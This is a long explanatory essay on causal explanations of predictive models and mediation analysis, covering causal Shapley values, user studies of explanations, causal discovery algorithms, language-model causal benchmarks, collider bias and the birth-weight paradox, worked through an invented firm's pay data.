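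The third test used real blood cells, some of them treated with interferon-β, a protein that triggers an immune response. The network used 6,941 genes to predict whether a cell had been treated, and the causal graph came from a database of known gene interactions. The new method ranked transcription factors that respond to interferon well above other genes, and its score on this was two to three times that of the other methods. It did much worse than they did at finding the genes whose activity changed most clearly, which made up 34% to 52% of its top ten, depending on the type of cell, compared with 94% to 100% for the other methods.

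Michiels and colleagues explain that controlling genes often change little themselves, so a method that looks for causes should rank them above the genes that react. This is plausible, but the list of responsive transcription factors came from another program's analysis of other cells in the same data set, and nobody switched the genes off to see what happened. The test therefore shows that the method finds different genes, but gives weaker evidence that they are the causes.

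### When the graph is wrong

All these methods depend on the graph, and most of the tests supplied a correct one. Michiels and colleagues also damaged the graph of their simulated cells on purpose. They altered a share of the arrows among the core genes and measured the score again:

| Share of arrows altered | Removed | Reversed | False arrows added |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.8 | 97.8 | 97.8 |
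| 25% | 93.3 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| 50% | 89.5 | 61.8 | 95.4 |
| 75% | 70.4 | 50.7 | 93.9 |

Reversed arrows did the most harm. False arrows did little harm, probably because the method estimates each arrow's strength from the data, and the estimates for false arrows were close to zero. False arrows could do more harm in practice, because people usually draw them between variables that do vary together, and then the estimated strength will not be close to zero.

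For example, an analyst who believes a parking space helps people stay at the firm might draw an arrow from parking to experience. Causal Shapley values would then give "no parking space" −1,500, and asymmetric values would give it −3,000. The data would fit this graph just as well as the correct one.

Even with a correct graph, the gene method goes wrong when a variable's causes interact, because it estimates the variable by adding up their separate contributions. In simulations with two causes, the error in the indirect credit had an average correlation of 0.57 with the product of the causes when they interacted, and 0.09 when they did not. However, the errors were no larger when the causes interacted, at about 29% of the indirect credit in both groups. Leaving one of the two causes out of the graph led to much larger errors, typically 74% and 79%. If two variables share a hidden cause,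 the method counts the hidden cause's influence as part of a direct effect.

An analyst who uses a method without a graph still makes these assumptions. Heskes and colleagues prove that marginal values are the causal values for a graph in which hidden common causes produce every association between the inputs. Conditional values are the causal values for a graph in which all the inputs affect one another, and neither graph describes the pay example.

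Causal SHAP, which Woon Yee Ng and colleagues published in 2025, first estimates the graph from the data by causal discovery. (Urbaniak and colleagues use the same name for the method of Heskes and colleagues.) Estimating the graph introduces errors, and at the invented firm it could not settle the main question, because the counts for gender, experience and pay are identical to those for parking, experience and pay. A program given either table without the column names would draw the same graph and assign the same credits.

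## Do people read explanations of predictions as causal claims?

Most people who use a prediction see only a sentence or a chart explaining it before they decide what to do. *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions* (Tešić and Hahn, 2022) studied how people interpret such explanations, in two experiments with a total of 364 participants.

They used counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the inputs that would have changed a model's output. For example, a bank's system might report that it would have approved a loan if the applicant had earned £30,000. Like a rule, such a statement can be accurate about the model without describing any cause in the world.

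The wording may still invite a causal reading, because people often judge causes by imagining alternatives. Suppose a runner takes a painkiller that causes fatigue and then loses a race. People blame the painkiller more if they know of another one that doesn't cause fatigue than if the other one causes it too.

### Advice for a friend

In the first experiment, 93 people in the UK and Ireland imagined that a friend called Tom wanted a higher salary and had asked for advice. Tešić and Hahn randomly divided them into three groups:

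- 30 people read only that various factors are related to salary.
- 31 people read that an AI system used these factors and had predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000, which was close to the UK median.
- 32 people read the same prediction, with a counterfactual explanation for each factor.

Of the nine factors, an advanced degree and the choice between the public and private sectors are plausible causes of salary. Expensive clothes, expensive haircuts and a rented penthouse are more likely effects. An office plant and a smart watch have no obvious connection with pay. The other two factors were hours of sleep and frequent skiing trips. Every explanation had the same form. For example, if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000.

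For each factor, participants rated from 0 to 100 to what extent they expected people with that factor to have higher salaries, how confident they were in that answer, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom adopt the factor to earn more. The recommendation measured causal belief, because someone can expect penthouse tenants to be well paid without advising Tom to rent a penthouse. Where the time or expense involved might put participants off recommending a factor, they were told to assume that Tom had the time and money.

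The table gives the main comparisons from both experiments among people who saw no warning. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups did not really differ. Researchers usually treat values below 0.05 as statistically significant.

| Comparison | Rating | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction against no AI | Expected link with salary | Different (p = 0.03) | Different (p = 0.001) |
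| Prediction against no AI | Recommendation to Tom | No clear difference (p = 0.74) | Higher (p < 0.001) |
| Explanation against prediction | Expected link with salary | No clear difference (p = 0.36) | No clear difference (p = 0.31) |
| Explanation against prediction | Recommendation to Tom | Higher (p < 0.001) | Higher (p = 0.02) |

In the first experiment, a prediction alone changed people's views about which factors go with high pay but did not make them more willing to act on those factors. Adding an explanation made them more willing to act, but did not further change what they expected to go with high pay. Tešić and Hahn conclude that the explanations changed beliefs about causes, and that people were not simply confusing a good predictor with a cause.

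The explanations had no clear effect on recommendations about degrees and sectors. Most people already recommended these, so their ratings had little room to rise. The overall effect came from the other seven factors, most of which would be poor things to recommend.

The effect was small, and Tešić and Hahn judged that the first experiment had too few participants. They recruited a larger sample of 271 people for the second, and the explanations again raised recommendations. This time the prediction alone raised them too, which the first experiment had not found.

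### What a warning note changed

In the second experiment, Tešić and Hahn also tested a remedy, a note about correlation and causation. They split each of the three groups in two, giving six groups of 44 to 46 people, and showed the note to one half of each. The version for people who saw explanations began "AI systems learn correlations in data". It added that a factor correlated with higher salary need not cause it, and that the explanations too were about correlations. Those participants saw the note on its own page and again before they answered the questions.

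Among people who saw explanations, the note lowered the recommendations (p = 0.01). Their ratings were then about the same as those of people who saw only a prediction (p = 0.63 for the groups without and with a note), but still higher than those of people who saw a similar note and no AI (p = 0.002). The note therefore removed roughly what the explanations had added and left what the prediction had added. It made no clear difference to people who saw only a prediction (p = 0.39). Tešić and Hahn report significance tests rather than average ratings, so the size of the reduction in points is not available.

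The note lowered recommendations for almost every factor, which is a drawback as well as a success. People who read it learned that some of the correlations might not be causal, but not which ones. At the invented firm, the same note would cast equal doubt on the rules about gender, parking and experience. A director who took it seriously might stop worrying about parking, but might also dismiss gender and experience, which are real causes.

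Both experiments used an imaginary AI system in which any one of nine changes, even adding an office plant, would reverse the prediction, which would rarely be true of a real model. Participants also considered the factors one at a time, and nothing suggested that one acted through another. The experiments show that people can take a statement about a model as advice about the world, but they don't show whether people confuse direct and indirect effects.

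Tešić and Hahn expect explanations to have at least as much influence in subjects people know less about than salaries. They also suspect that an explanation combining several factors would have less influence than a simple one, though it might take longer to read and be less satisfying.

### Explanations that leave gender out

Readers can also make the opposite mistake of concluding that gender played no part because the explanation does not mention it. No experiment covered here directly tests whether readers draw this conclusion. The closest is in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl, 2024), where 600 people read 14 short biographies and decided whether each one described a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer every time, and participants earned a small bonus for each correct decision.

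One group saw only the recommendations. A second also saw highlights on job-related words that had influenced the system, such as "faculty", "kindergarten" and "phd". The third saw highlights on gendered words, which included "husband", "wife" and pronouns, as well as words correlated with gender, such as "dance" and "engineering".

The highlights were genuine, because Schoeffer and colleagues had trained two models on separate vocabularies and chosen biographies for which both gave the same answer. The recommendations were right for eight of the 14 biographies. All six mistakes followed stereotypes, with three female professors labelled as teachers and three male teachers labelled as professors.

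| | No highlights | Job-related words | Gendered words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants' accuracy | 59.5% | 56.9% | 58.0% |
| How fair they thought the AI was (1 to 5) | Not asked | 3.53 | 2.54 |
| Gap between women and men professors mistaken for teachers | 19.3 points | Wider | 9.7 points |

The differences in accuracy were not significant (p = 0.26). People who saw gendered highlights overrode the AI more often than people who saw job-related ones, but they were no better at picking out its mistakes. Across the two groups with highlights, people who thought the system less fair rejected more of its recommendations, both right and wrong. Those who thought it least fair rejected 52%, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest.

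The gap between women and men halved in the gendered group because participants mistook fewer women professors, but more men professors, for teachers. To an employer who looked only at the gap, the explanations would seem to have helped people correct the AI.

The result for job-related words is more relevant to the pay example. These participants saw the same recommendations, with the same stereotyped mistakes, but they thought the system was fairer, and their own decisions widened the gap. An earlier study of the same kind of biographies found that a model's errors still differ by gender even without pronouns or other explicit signs of gender in its input. Job-related words can carry some of the same information.

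A marginal attribution assigns zero to gender, which could similarly reassure the woman with short experience. Schoeffer and colleagues measured perceived fairness and reliance, not beliefs about causes, so their study makes this misreading plausible but doesn't demonstrate it.

### The experiment nobody has run

The obvious next test is to show some people ordinary attributions and others causal ones, then ask both groups to predict the effect of an intervention. No published user study appears to have done this, or to have tested whether readers notice a missing mediator.

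The nearest recent study is *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), which built causal graphs of how an agent plays a simple strategy game, with variables such as the number of enemy barracks. Experts tried the tool in an exploratory study, and their feedback suggests that they found it useful for inspecting the agent's strategy. But the study was about understanding a game, not about telling direct effects from indirect ones.

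Other new work tests either readers' understanding or a causal method, but not both. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) varied how correct a set of feature attributions was and measured whether people could predict the model's output. Someone could predict the output perfectly and still be wrong about what effects the inputs have in the world. *Causal SHAP* (2025), which estimates its own causal graph, tests its scores computationally but not with readers.

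Research on rules has a similar gap. *A review of possible effects of cognitive biases on the interpretation* (2018) describes twenty biases that could distort how people read rules learned from data. It also reports that early calls to study the psychology of such rules had led to little further work.

Readers may also draw the wrong conclusion from a causal graph. In the chain from gender through experience to pay, once we know someone's experience, their gender adds nothing to a forecast of their pay. This follows from the causal Markov condition. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), people's judgements can follow the condition when causes always produce their effects, or when there is enough data to remove doubt about the correlations, but people reliably violate it when relationships are noisier, involve real-world variables, and have to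 be remembered rather than chosen from a list.

Pay is a familiar topic, and in most firms it varies unpredictably, so a director who had studied the graph might still expect a woman to earn less than a man with the same experience. It would be safer to add a sentence saying that they earn the same.

### What an explanation should state

In July 2026, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* proposed a checklist for studies that report attributions. Its ten items fall into three groups:

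| Group | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | The model and the output being explained; what counts as an input; the baseline |
| The method | How absent inputs are filled in; the order, path or sampling used; which mathematical properties hold; approximation error |
| The evidence | Whether the attribution depends on what the model learned; its faithfulness and stability; known ways it could mislead |

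For the woman with short experience, stating how absent inputs are handled would show whether her attribution is marginal, which gives gender zero, or conditional, which gives it −1,500. Stating the baseline would show that the −11,000 for experience is measured from the firm's average of 51,000. Without the baseline, a reader might assume that long experience would raise her predicted pay by 11,000, when the increase would be 20,000. The survey found a similar error in published work, the claim that a one-unit increase in an input changes the prediction by the amount of its attribution.

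The checklist is less useful for separating direct from indirect influence. Causal misreading falls under the last item, as one of the known ways an attribution can mislead, but the checklist does not include a causal graph, a list of mediators, or a choice between total and direct effects. The survey was not about this distinction, and it treats causal attribution as an open problem.

One of the survey's own examples fills in the checklist for a credit-risk model with 14 inputs. It reports under the last item that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, and warns that the method gives too little credit to their joint effect. But income is the denominator of that ratio, so a change in income also changes the ratio unless debt changes in proportion. Some of the credit given to the ratio may therefore reflect an indirect effect of income. An applicant who wanted to know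 how much a pay rise would help would need to know about that indirect effect, which the correlation does not show.

Four additions would cover the pay example, and they apply to rules as well as attributions. An explanation should state:

1. whether it describes the data, the model or causes in the world;
2. whether any effect it reports is total or direct;
3. which mediators the analyst considered;
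4. what would change if somebody intervened, and on what assumptions.

The rule "woman, so below 50,000" could then become:

> At this firm, 60% of women and 30% of men earn less than 50,000. Being a woman lowers average pay by 6,000, entirely because fewer women have long experience (40%, against 70% of men). Women and men with the same experience earn the same, so ordering equal pay for equal experience would change nobody's salary. If women gained long experience as often as men do, their average pay would rise from 48,000 to 54,000. These conclusions assume that the difference in experience arose from how the firm treats women, not from whom it hired.

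The first sentence describes the data and the rest describe causes. The last sentence matters because the records could look the same if the firm had recruited more experienced men.

Applying the same four points to the parking rule separates two statements that had the same confidence:

| | "Woman, so below 50,000" | "No parking space, so below 50,000" |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group below 50,000 | 60% | 60% |
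| Total effect on average pay | −6,000 | 0 |
| Direct effect | 0 | 0 |
| Role of experience | Mediator | Common cause |
| Useful intervention | Give women the same chance of long experience | None, since more spaces would not raise pay |

Unlike a general warning about correlation, this gives the director a reason to ignore parking and a reason to act on gender.

An attribution needs a similar addition. The woman with short experience should see, next to the zero for gender, a note that women at this firm are less likely to gain long experience, which makes their average pay 6,000 lower than men's.

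The firm with two pay scales would need a longer statement, because the benefit of each reform depends on which comes first. Any figure for the benefit of one reform should come with a note on whether the other has already happened.

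## Can data alone reveal that one variable acts only through another?

To say that women earn less "entirely because fewer women have long experience" is to claim that no arrow runs directly from gender to pay. Payroll records offer a simple check. If gender affects pay only through experience, and nothing else links the two, then pay is independent of gender among people with the same experience:

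pay ⊥ gender | experience

The sign ⊥ means "is independent of" and the bar means "given".

The original firm passes the test because experience alone sets pay there, while the firm with two pay scales fails. However, the original firm also passes with pay and experience swapped. Each person's experience can be worked out exactly from their pay, so among people with the same pay, gender adds nothing to a forecast of experience. The data alone therefore can't rule out pay as the mediator.

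Real pay is less regular. Suppose that, because of bonuses, 90% of people with long experience and 20% of people with short experience earn more than 50,000, whether they are men or women. Overall, 69% of men and 48% of women earn more than 50,000, and experience still accounts for the whole difference. But pay no longer accounts for the difference in experience between men and women, because among people who earn more than 50,000, 91% of the men have long experience, compared with 75% of the women.

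### Different graphs, same data

Passing the check does not establish the chain, because three graphs with experience in the middle imply the same pattern:

| Graph | Are gender and pay related? | Are they related among people with the same experience? |
|---|---|---|
| gender → experience → pay | Yes | No |
| gender ← experience ← pay | Yes | No |
| gender ← experience → pay | Yes | No |
| gender → experience ← pay | No | Yes |

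Only the collider in the last row implies different independences. The other three graphs imply the same ones, so they form a Markov equivalence class. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction*, Sun, Nogueira and colleagues (2026) state that a causal claim follows from the data only if it holds in every graph in the class. "Gender affects pay" holds in only one of the three, so it would not follow even from data on a million employees.

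Outside knowledge can settle which graph is correct. Years of service do not change a person's gender, which rules out the second and third graphs. Dates also help, because an effect cannot come before its cause. They do not rule out a hidden common cause, though, and for many pairs of variables the order is unclear. Experience and job role, for example, can each affect the other over a career.

*Causal SHAP* estimates its own causal graph before dividing credit among the variables. When the data don't settle an arrow's direction, it averages the effects over the graphs that fit the data. Here it would average one graph in which gender affects pay with two in which it does not, so the result would not match any of the three.

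### How the PC algorithm finds a mediator

A fourth variable can sometimes distinguish between causal explanations that fit the data on the other three equally well. Suppose the firm's northern site offers better training, so that 80% of men and 50% of women there gain long experience, compared with 60% and 30% in the south. Each site has 250 men and 250 women, and site affects pay only through experience.

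The PC algorithm, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the best-known method of causal discovery, which means inferring a causal graph from patterns of dependence. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025), in *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, describe its stages. At the firm they would go like this:

1. Draw a line between every pair of variables. Gender, site, experience and pay give six lines.
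2. Delete the line between any two variables that are independent. Gender and site are, because each site has as many men as women.
3. Delete the line between any two variables that become independent once the analyst holds others fixed, and note which ones did it. Given experience, pay is independent of both gender and site. Three lines remain, and all of them end at experience.
4. Find the colliders. Gender and site each have a line to experience but not to each other, and they were independent *without* holding experience fixed. Only a collider fits, so gender → experience ← site.
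5. Propagate. An arrow from pay to experience would make another collider, in which gender and pay were unrelated until somebody held experience fixed. Stage 3 found the opposite, so the arrow runs from experience to pay.

The program has recovered the whole graph without anyone telling it that gender comes first.

If parking replaces gender, site and parking are related. More people in the north have long experience, so more of them have a space, about 265 of 500 compared with 235 in the south. Parking and site become independent only once experience is known. There is no collider, so PC leaves all three lines without a direction. The records for gender and parking were identical with only three variables, but adding site as a fourth distinguishes a cause of experience from an effect of it.

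Whether the fourth variable settles every direction depends on where it enters the graph. If the northern site paid a regional allowance instead of offering better training, site would affect pay but not experience. PC would then return experience → pay ← site and leave the line between gender and experience undirected. An analyst would have to use outside knowledge to direct that line.

### What the algorithm assumes

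According to *Causal Discovery for Manufacturing Domains* (2016), the PC algorithm finds every causal direction that independences can reveal if its independence tests are perfect and three assumptions hold. The first is the causal Markov condition, which means that a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. The second is that no two variables share a hidden cause. The third is faithfulness, which means that no independence arises by coincidence.

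Hesslow's contraceptive pill example violates faithfulness if the pill's two effects on thrombosis cancel exactly. The original firm's pay scale also violates it. Experience and pay determine each other at that firm, so PC could delete the lines from gender to pay and from gender to experience, leaving gender connected to nothing.

Payroll data are more likely to violate the assumption about hidden causes. Suppose that ambition, which nobody records, raises both experience and pay. Women who gain long experience despite the obstacles may then be more ambitious than men with the same experience, and so their pay will differ. PC would keep the line between gender and pay, and an analyst would mistake it for a direct effect.

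Fast Causal Inference (FCI) drops this assumption and draws weaker conclusions. *Algorithmic Blindness in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that each mark on its edges records what all the compatible structures have in common. In the example with better training in the north, FCI would keep the arrow from experience to pay. Between gender and experience, it would put an arrowhead at experience, which means that experience does not cause gender. It would put a circle at gender, which means that gender may cause experience or that something hidden may affect both. A double-headed arrow would mean that the two variables share a hidden cause and neither affects the other.

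An arrow in FCI's output also has a weaker meaning than one in PC's. It means that A causes B by some route, possibly through a mediator already in the graph, so the arrow alone doesn't show whether the effect is direct.

### Clues in the noise

Some methods can find a causal direction that independence tests cannot determine, by making assumptions about the variation in an effect that its cause does not explain. Suppose equal numbers of trainees have one, two or three years of service. Each earns 30,000, plus 1,000 for each year of service, plus a bonus of 0 or 1,000 decided by a coin toss.

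| Pay | Possible years of service |
|---|---|
| 31,000 | 1 |
| 32,000 | 1 or 2 |
| 33,000 | 2 or 3 |
| 34,000 | 3 |

Someone who knows a trainee's years of service is always uncertain about pay by the same 1,000. Uncertainty about years given pay varies, because the years can be worked out exactly from pay of 31,000 or 34,000 but not from pay in between. The leftover variation is therefore independent of the supposed cause only when we treat years as the cause of pay.

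Additive-noise methods apply this idea. One of them, according to *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (2026), fits a regression and then tests whether its errors (residuals) are independent. *Causal Discovery with Continuous Additive Noise Models* (2013) shows that such models can identify the entire graph under suitable restrictions. LiNGAM, a related method, assumes straight-line relationships and noise that does not follow a normal distribution (bell curve). If the relationship is a straight line and everything is normally distributed, both directions fit equally well, so the fit does not indicate which variable is the cause.

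The method requires the stronger assumption that the noise is independent of the cause. If the firm gave larger bonuses to people with longer service, that assumption would be false, and the method could fail or give the wrong causal direction.

### A missing arrow or too little data?

PC deletes a line when a test finds no relationship, so a weak direct effect and no direct effect can produce the same graph. Suppose that women at the firm with bonuses were three percentage points less likely than men with the same experience to earn more than 50,000. A test at the usual 5% threshold would detect the difference only about a quarter of the time with 1,000 employees, but about 98% of the time with 10,000 employees in the same proportions. A small employer could easily miss a direct effect of gender on pay and report that there is none.

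One missed relationship can also change other arrows. The difference in parking between the two sites, 265 spaces against 235, has a p-value of about 0.06. At the 5% threshold, PC would therefore treat parking and site as unrelated, infer a collider at experience, and draw an arrow from parking to experience. Propagation would then add an arrow from experience to pay, making parking an indirect cause of higher pay. With 10,000 employees, this mistake would be very unlikely.

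More data does not help with every error, and would not remove the false direct effect that misrecorded experience creates.

### How well do these methods work?

Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025), in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*, compared methods on four graphs based on expert judgement, three about diseases and one about bus delays in Sweden. Where no real records were available, they simulated data from the graph. They also tested a language model by giving it only the names and descriptions of the variables and asking what each one affects, one variable at a time.

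The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of proposed arrows that are correct with the share of true arrows found. A perfect graph scores 1.

| Method | COVID-19 in the lungs | Alzheimer's disease | Swedish buses | COVID-19 complications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 0.07 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| FCI | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| LiNGAM | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
| Additive noise | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
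| Language model | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| PC with the model's arrows | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.07 |

The first three graphs have 11 variables each and the last has 63. No method recovered the 63-variable graph well. On the Alzheimer's graph, LiNGAM did much better than the additive-noise method, although the simulated data broke LiNGAM's assumptions and satisfied those of the additive-noise method, so meeting a method's assumptions evidently did not guarantee an accurate graph.

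The combined method in the last row scored best, but it has a drawback for anyone looking for mediators. In this method, PC cannot delete an arrow that came from the language model, even when the data show that the two variables are independent given a third. If the language model's output included a direct arrow from gender to pay, that arrow would remain whatever the result of the test for mediation.

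Srivastava and colleagues chose recent graphs because language models may have memorised the older ones. The models they tested could list every arrow in some well-known benchmarks when given only the benchmark's name and variables.

### Language models and indirect causes

An F1 score does not show which mistakes a method makes. Kitson and Constantinou (2026) broke the mistakes down in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, using 26 published graphs with 8 to 70 variables. They gave three algorithms, including PC, samples of 10,000 simulated records. Three small commercial language models received no data, only disguised variable names and, in half of the requests, descriptions.

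| | Algorithms | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| True arrows found, in either direction | 80% | 60% |
| Of those, pointing the right way | 77% | 96% |
| False arrows that reverse a true one | 60% | 7% |
| False arrows that skip a mediator | Not reported | 31% |
| False arrows between effects of a common cause | Not reported | 30% |

The algorithms were better at deciding which variables to connect, while the models more accurately chose the direction of each arrow. The pay example needs both, since the records show that gender and pay are unrelated once experience is taken into account, and we know from general knowledge that gender comes first. Averaging the two sources gave a mean F1 of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the algorithms and 0.57 for the models. With 1,000 records, the combined score fell to 0.67. Kitson and Constantinou acknowledge that their data had no errors or hidden variables,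 which probably raised the algorithms' scores.

The tendency to skip mediators also appears in a much larger test. In *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whose trained parameters are public about 2.5 million questions on whether one variable directly causes another in one of six published graphs. When the effect was only indirect, the models wrongly called it direct 40.0% of the time. They made the same mistake for 36.0% of reversed pairs and 28.2% of all other unconnected pairs. In about four-fifths of the errors on indirect pairs, the model stated a confidence of at least 80%.

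Giving models "no direct edge" as an explicit option did not reliably help. On the largest graph, models still wrongly connected 13% to 91% of the unconnected pairs. Agreement across differently worded prompts was a better guide than stated confidence. Among the larger models, keeping only arrows that at least four of five prompts supported raised the share of correct arrows from 25% to 33%.

Some of these "errors" may be matters of definition, since an expert drawing one of the graphs could reasonably have included or omitted a direct arrow. How the question is asked also matters, because whether an effect counts as direct depends on which other variables are listed. Vashishtha, Reddy and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Order*, prove that even a perfect expert, if asked about pairs in isolation, would add a false arrow from each variable to every variable it affects only indirectly. At the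 invented firm, gender affects two variables but only one of them directly, so the expert would add one false arrow, from gender to pay.

Vashishtha and colleagues therefore suggest asking only for the order in which variables can affect one another. The order "gender, experience, pay" is correct whether or not gender also affects pay directly, and that question can be left to be answered from the data. PC can use the order to choose directions for the lines it has left undirected.

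Asking a model about each open line in turn is riskier. *CauTion* (2026) warns that one wrong answer can force others, because the algorithm propagates each direction before asking the next question. In the parking example, PC left three lines open. If a model's answer were that parking affects experience, propagation would immediately make experience a cause of both pay and site.

A mostly correct graph can still be useless for a question about one path. Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Thoughts for LLM Causal Discovery with a Fairness-Pathway Case Study*, looked at an Alzheimer's graph in which sex affects a cognitive test score only through brain volume. They asked a small model, GPT-4o mini, for the graph in three ways and ran each five times:

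| Way of asking | Average F1 | Runs that kept the true path | Runs with no path from sex to score | Runs with a false direct arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pair at a time | 0.59 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| One variable at a time | 0.65 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Whole graphs, then merged | 0.69 | 0 | 4 | 1 |

The approach with the best overall score never kept the path. The arrow from sex to brain volume is only one of 19, but losing it removes the whole effect of sex. Someone checking for differences between the sexes would then find none and might be reassured. PC, given only 100 records, also found no path.

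Researchers have also tested whether language models can judge causal claims from a given set of independences. In the Corr2Cause benchmark, models read a description of a few lettered variables and judge whether a claim holds in every compatible graph. GPT-4 had an F1 score of 29 out of 100. Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar raised the score of o3-mini, a later OpenAI model, from 66 to 84 by giving it the stages of the PC algorithm one at a time. Sun and colleagues had models write down the equivalence class before judging the claim, which raised the score of Qwen3.5-27B from 77.5 to 86.5 and that of GPT-5.4-mini from 85.4 to 88.6.

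These scores measure deduction from perfect information, and a conventional program can solve the same puzzles exactly. Real records never include a list of which variables are independent.

Most of the models in these studies were small or are no longer current, and stronger ones may skip fewer mediators. But no model can determine from the independences alone which of three equivalent graphs is correct. It needs other information about the variables, as a human analyst does.

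### Changing the mediator

An experiment can provide information that the records lack. Roy and Parbhoo (2026) note in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that an intervention distinguishes a chain from a common cause. Changing the first variable in a chain changes the last, but changing one effect of a common cause does not change the other. The firm could, for example, assign parking spaces by lottery and see that pay does not change. Roy and Parbhoo wrongly describe the chain and common-cause graphs as not Markov equivalent, and their system asks a language model what an intervention would do instead of carrying one out.

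The firm cannot randomly assign gender, but it can randomly assign something that leads to experience, such as an early posting. Suppose, as before, that an early posting raises the chance of long experience from 30% to 80%, and that the firm now gives postings to a random half of its new recruits. If experience affects pay as it does at the firm with bonuses, 76% of the recruits who get a posting and 41% of those who don't will eventually earn more than 50,000. Ambition cannot explain the difference, because the postings were assigned at random. The result shows that experience raises pay, provided that a posting does not also raise pay in some other way, such as by introducing people to senior managers.

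The lottery would give men and women postings equally often, so it also tests whether gender affects pay by another route. If unequal postings were the only reason for the difference in experience, 55% of each group would gain long experience, and the pay gap among these recruits should close. If a pay gap remained after their experience became equal, gender would have to be linked to pay in some other way.

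An unplanned event can sometimes take the place of a lottery. If a new office created postings for everyone who joined in one year, the firm could compare them with people who joined the year before. This natural experiment would be weaker evidence than a lottery, because the two groups might differ in other ways, such as the job market when they started.

Even a well-run lottery does not prove that gender affects pay through experience. Suppose that being a woman limits experience only in engineering jobs, and that experience raises pay only in sales jobs. Across the firm, gender would affect experience and the lottery would show that experience affects pay, yet no woman would earn less because of lost experience. Any gender pay gap would have another cause, and the firm would find this out only by analysing the two kinds of job separately.

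## What can go wrong when the intermediate variable is held fixed?

Few firms will assign early postings by lottery, so most analysts look for a direct effect of gender on pay by comparing men and women with the same experience. This comparison can give the wrong answer even when the analyst already knows that gender affects experience and that experience affects pay.

In 1986 the psychologists Reuben Baron and David Kenny published a procedure based on this comparison, and it remained the usual test for mediation in psychology for decades. Applied to the firm, it goes like this:

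1. Check that gender predicts experience.
2. Check that experience predicts pay.
3. Check that gender predicts pay on its own, but no longer does so significantly once experience is in the regression too.

Baron and Kenny thought the evidence for mediation was strongest when the coefficient on gender fell to zero at the last step. Many researchers instead reported "full mediation" whenever the coefficient stopped being significant, which is a much weaker result. Suppose women in a sample of employees earn 8,000 less than men, with a standard error of 2,000. After the analyst adds experience, the estimated gap is 2,000, with a standard error of 1,500. The second estimate isn't significant (p = 0.18), but its 95% confidence interval runs from women earning 4,940 less than men to women earning 940 more. The sample is too small to tell whether the firm underpays women.

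The online guide *19.1 Traditional Approach* points out that a test of the indirect path often has more statistical power than a test of the direct one. A small study of a firm with both kinds of effect may therefore detect only the indirect effect, which makes the mediation look complete. The guide cites advice from Hayes and Scharkow (2013) not to claim complete mediation just because the direct coefficient is non-significant.

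The third step also fails when the direct and indirect effects cancel out, as they can with the contraceptive pill, because then there is no overall relationship to explain. More data would help with the problem of significance, but not with this one or the next.

### A mediator that is also a collider

The previous section mentioned that ambition might raise both experience and pay. Suppose that in a new version of the firm, half the men and half the women have a trait called drive, which nobody records. Pay is 40,000 for short experience and 60,000 for long, and drive adds 10,000 to either. Gender has no direct effect on pay, but it affects who reaches long experience. All driven people reach it, as do half of the other men, but none of the other women do.

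| Out of 100 women and 100 men | Women | Men | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driven, long experience | 50 | 50 | 70,000 |
| Not driven, long experience | 0 | 25 | 60,000 |
| Not driven, short experience | 50 | 25 | 40,000 |

Women with long experience average 70,000 and men with long experience average 66,667. An analyst who controls for experience would conclude that the firm favours women with long experience by 3,333. Because 75% of men have long experience, the mediation formula would turn this gap into a natural direct effect of +2,500, although the true direct effect is zero.

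Experience is a collider here as well as a mediator:

gender → experience ← drive → pay

Among people with long experience, every woman has drive, but only two-thirds of the men do. Holding experience fixed blocks the path from gender through experience to pay, but it also makes gender and drive related, and drive raises pay. Comparing all men with all women avoids this problem because drive is equally common in both sexes. The resulting gap of 5,000 is the true total effect.

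Epidemiologists call the error collider stratification bias. Banack, Mayeda and colleagues (2024) warn in *Collider stratification bias II* that the resulting estimates don't describe a causal effect in any population, including the one that supplied the data. This applies to the 3,333 figure, since no employee at the firm would earn 3,333 more by being a woman.

The bias can also hide discrimination. If the firm paid women with long experience 3,333 less than equally driven men, both sexes would average 66,667 with long experience and still earn 40,000 with short experience. The coefficient on gender would then be exactly zero after controlling for experience, no matter how many employees the firm had in these proportions. Baron and Kenny considered a zero coefficient the strongest evidence of mediation.

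### The birth-weight paradox

The best-known real case concerns smoking in pregnancy. Babies of smokers are more likely to die in their first weeks than babies of non-smokers. But in the early 1970s, the epidemiologist Jacob Yerushalmy reported that among babies of low birth weight, those of smokers had significantly lower death rates. According to *Methodological Challenges in International Comparisons of Perinatal Mortality*, above about 3,000 grams the babies of smokers had higher death rates. Later studies found similar reversals when they compared twins with single babies, older mothers with younger ones, and women with and without high blood pressure.

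Smoking lowers birth weight, so birth weight is a possible mediator. Birth defects and malnutrition also lower it, and they are much more dangerous to the baby. *The formal approach to quantitative causal inference in epidemiology* quotes an explanation by Tyler VanderWeele, whose four-way decomposition appeared earlier. When a smoker's baby is small, smoking is probably the reason, but a non-smoker's small baby must have some other cause, which may well be more dangerous.

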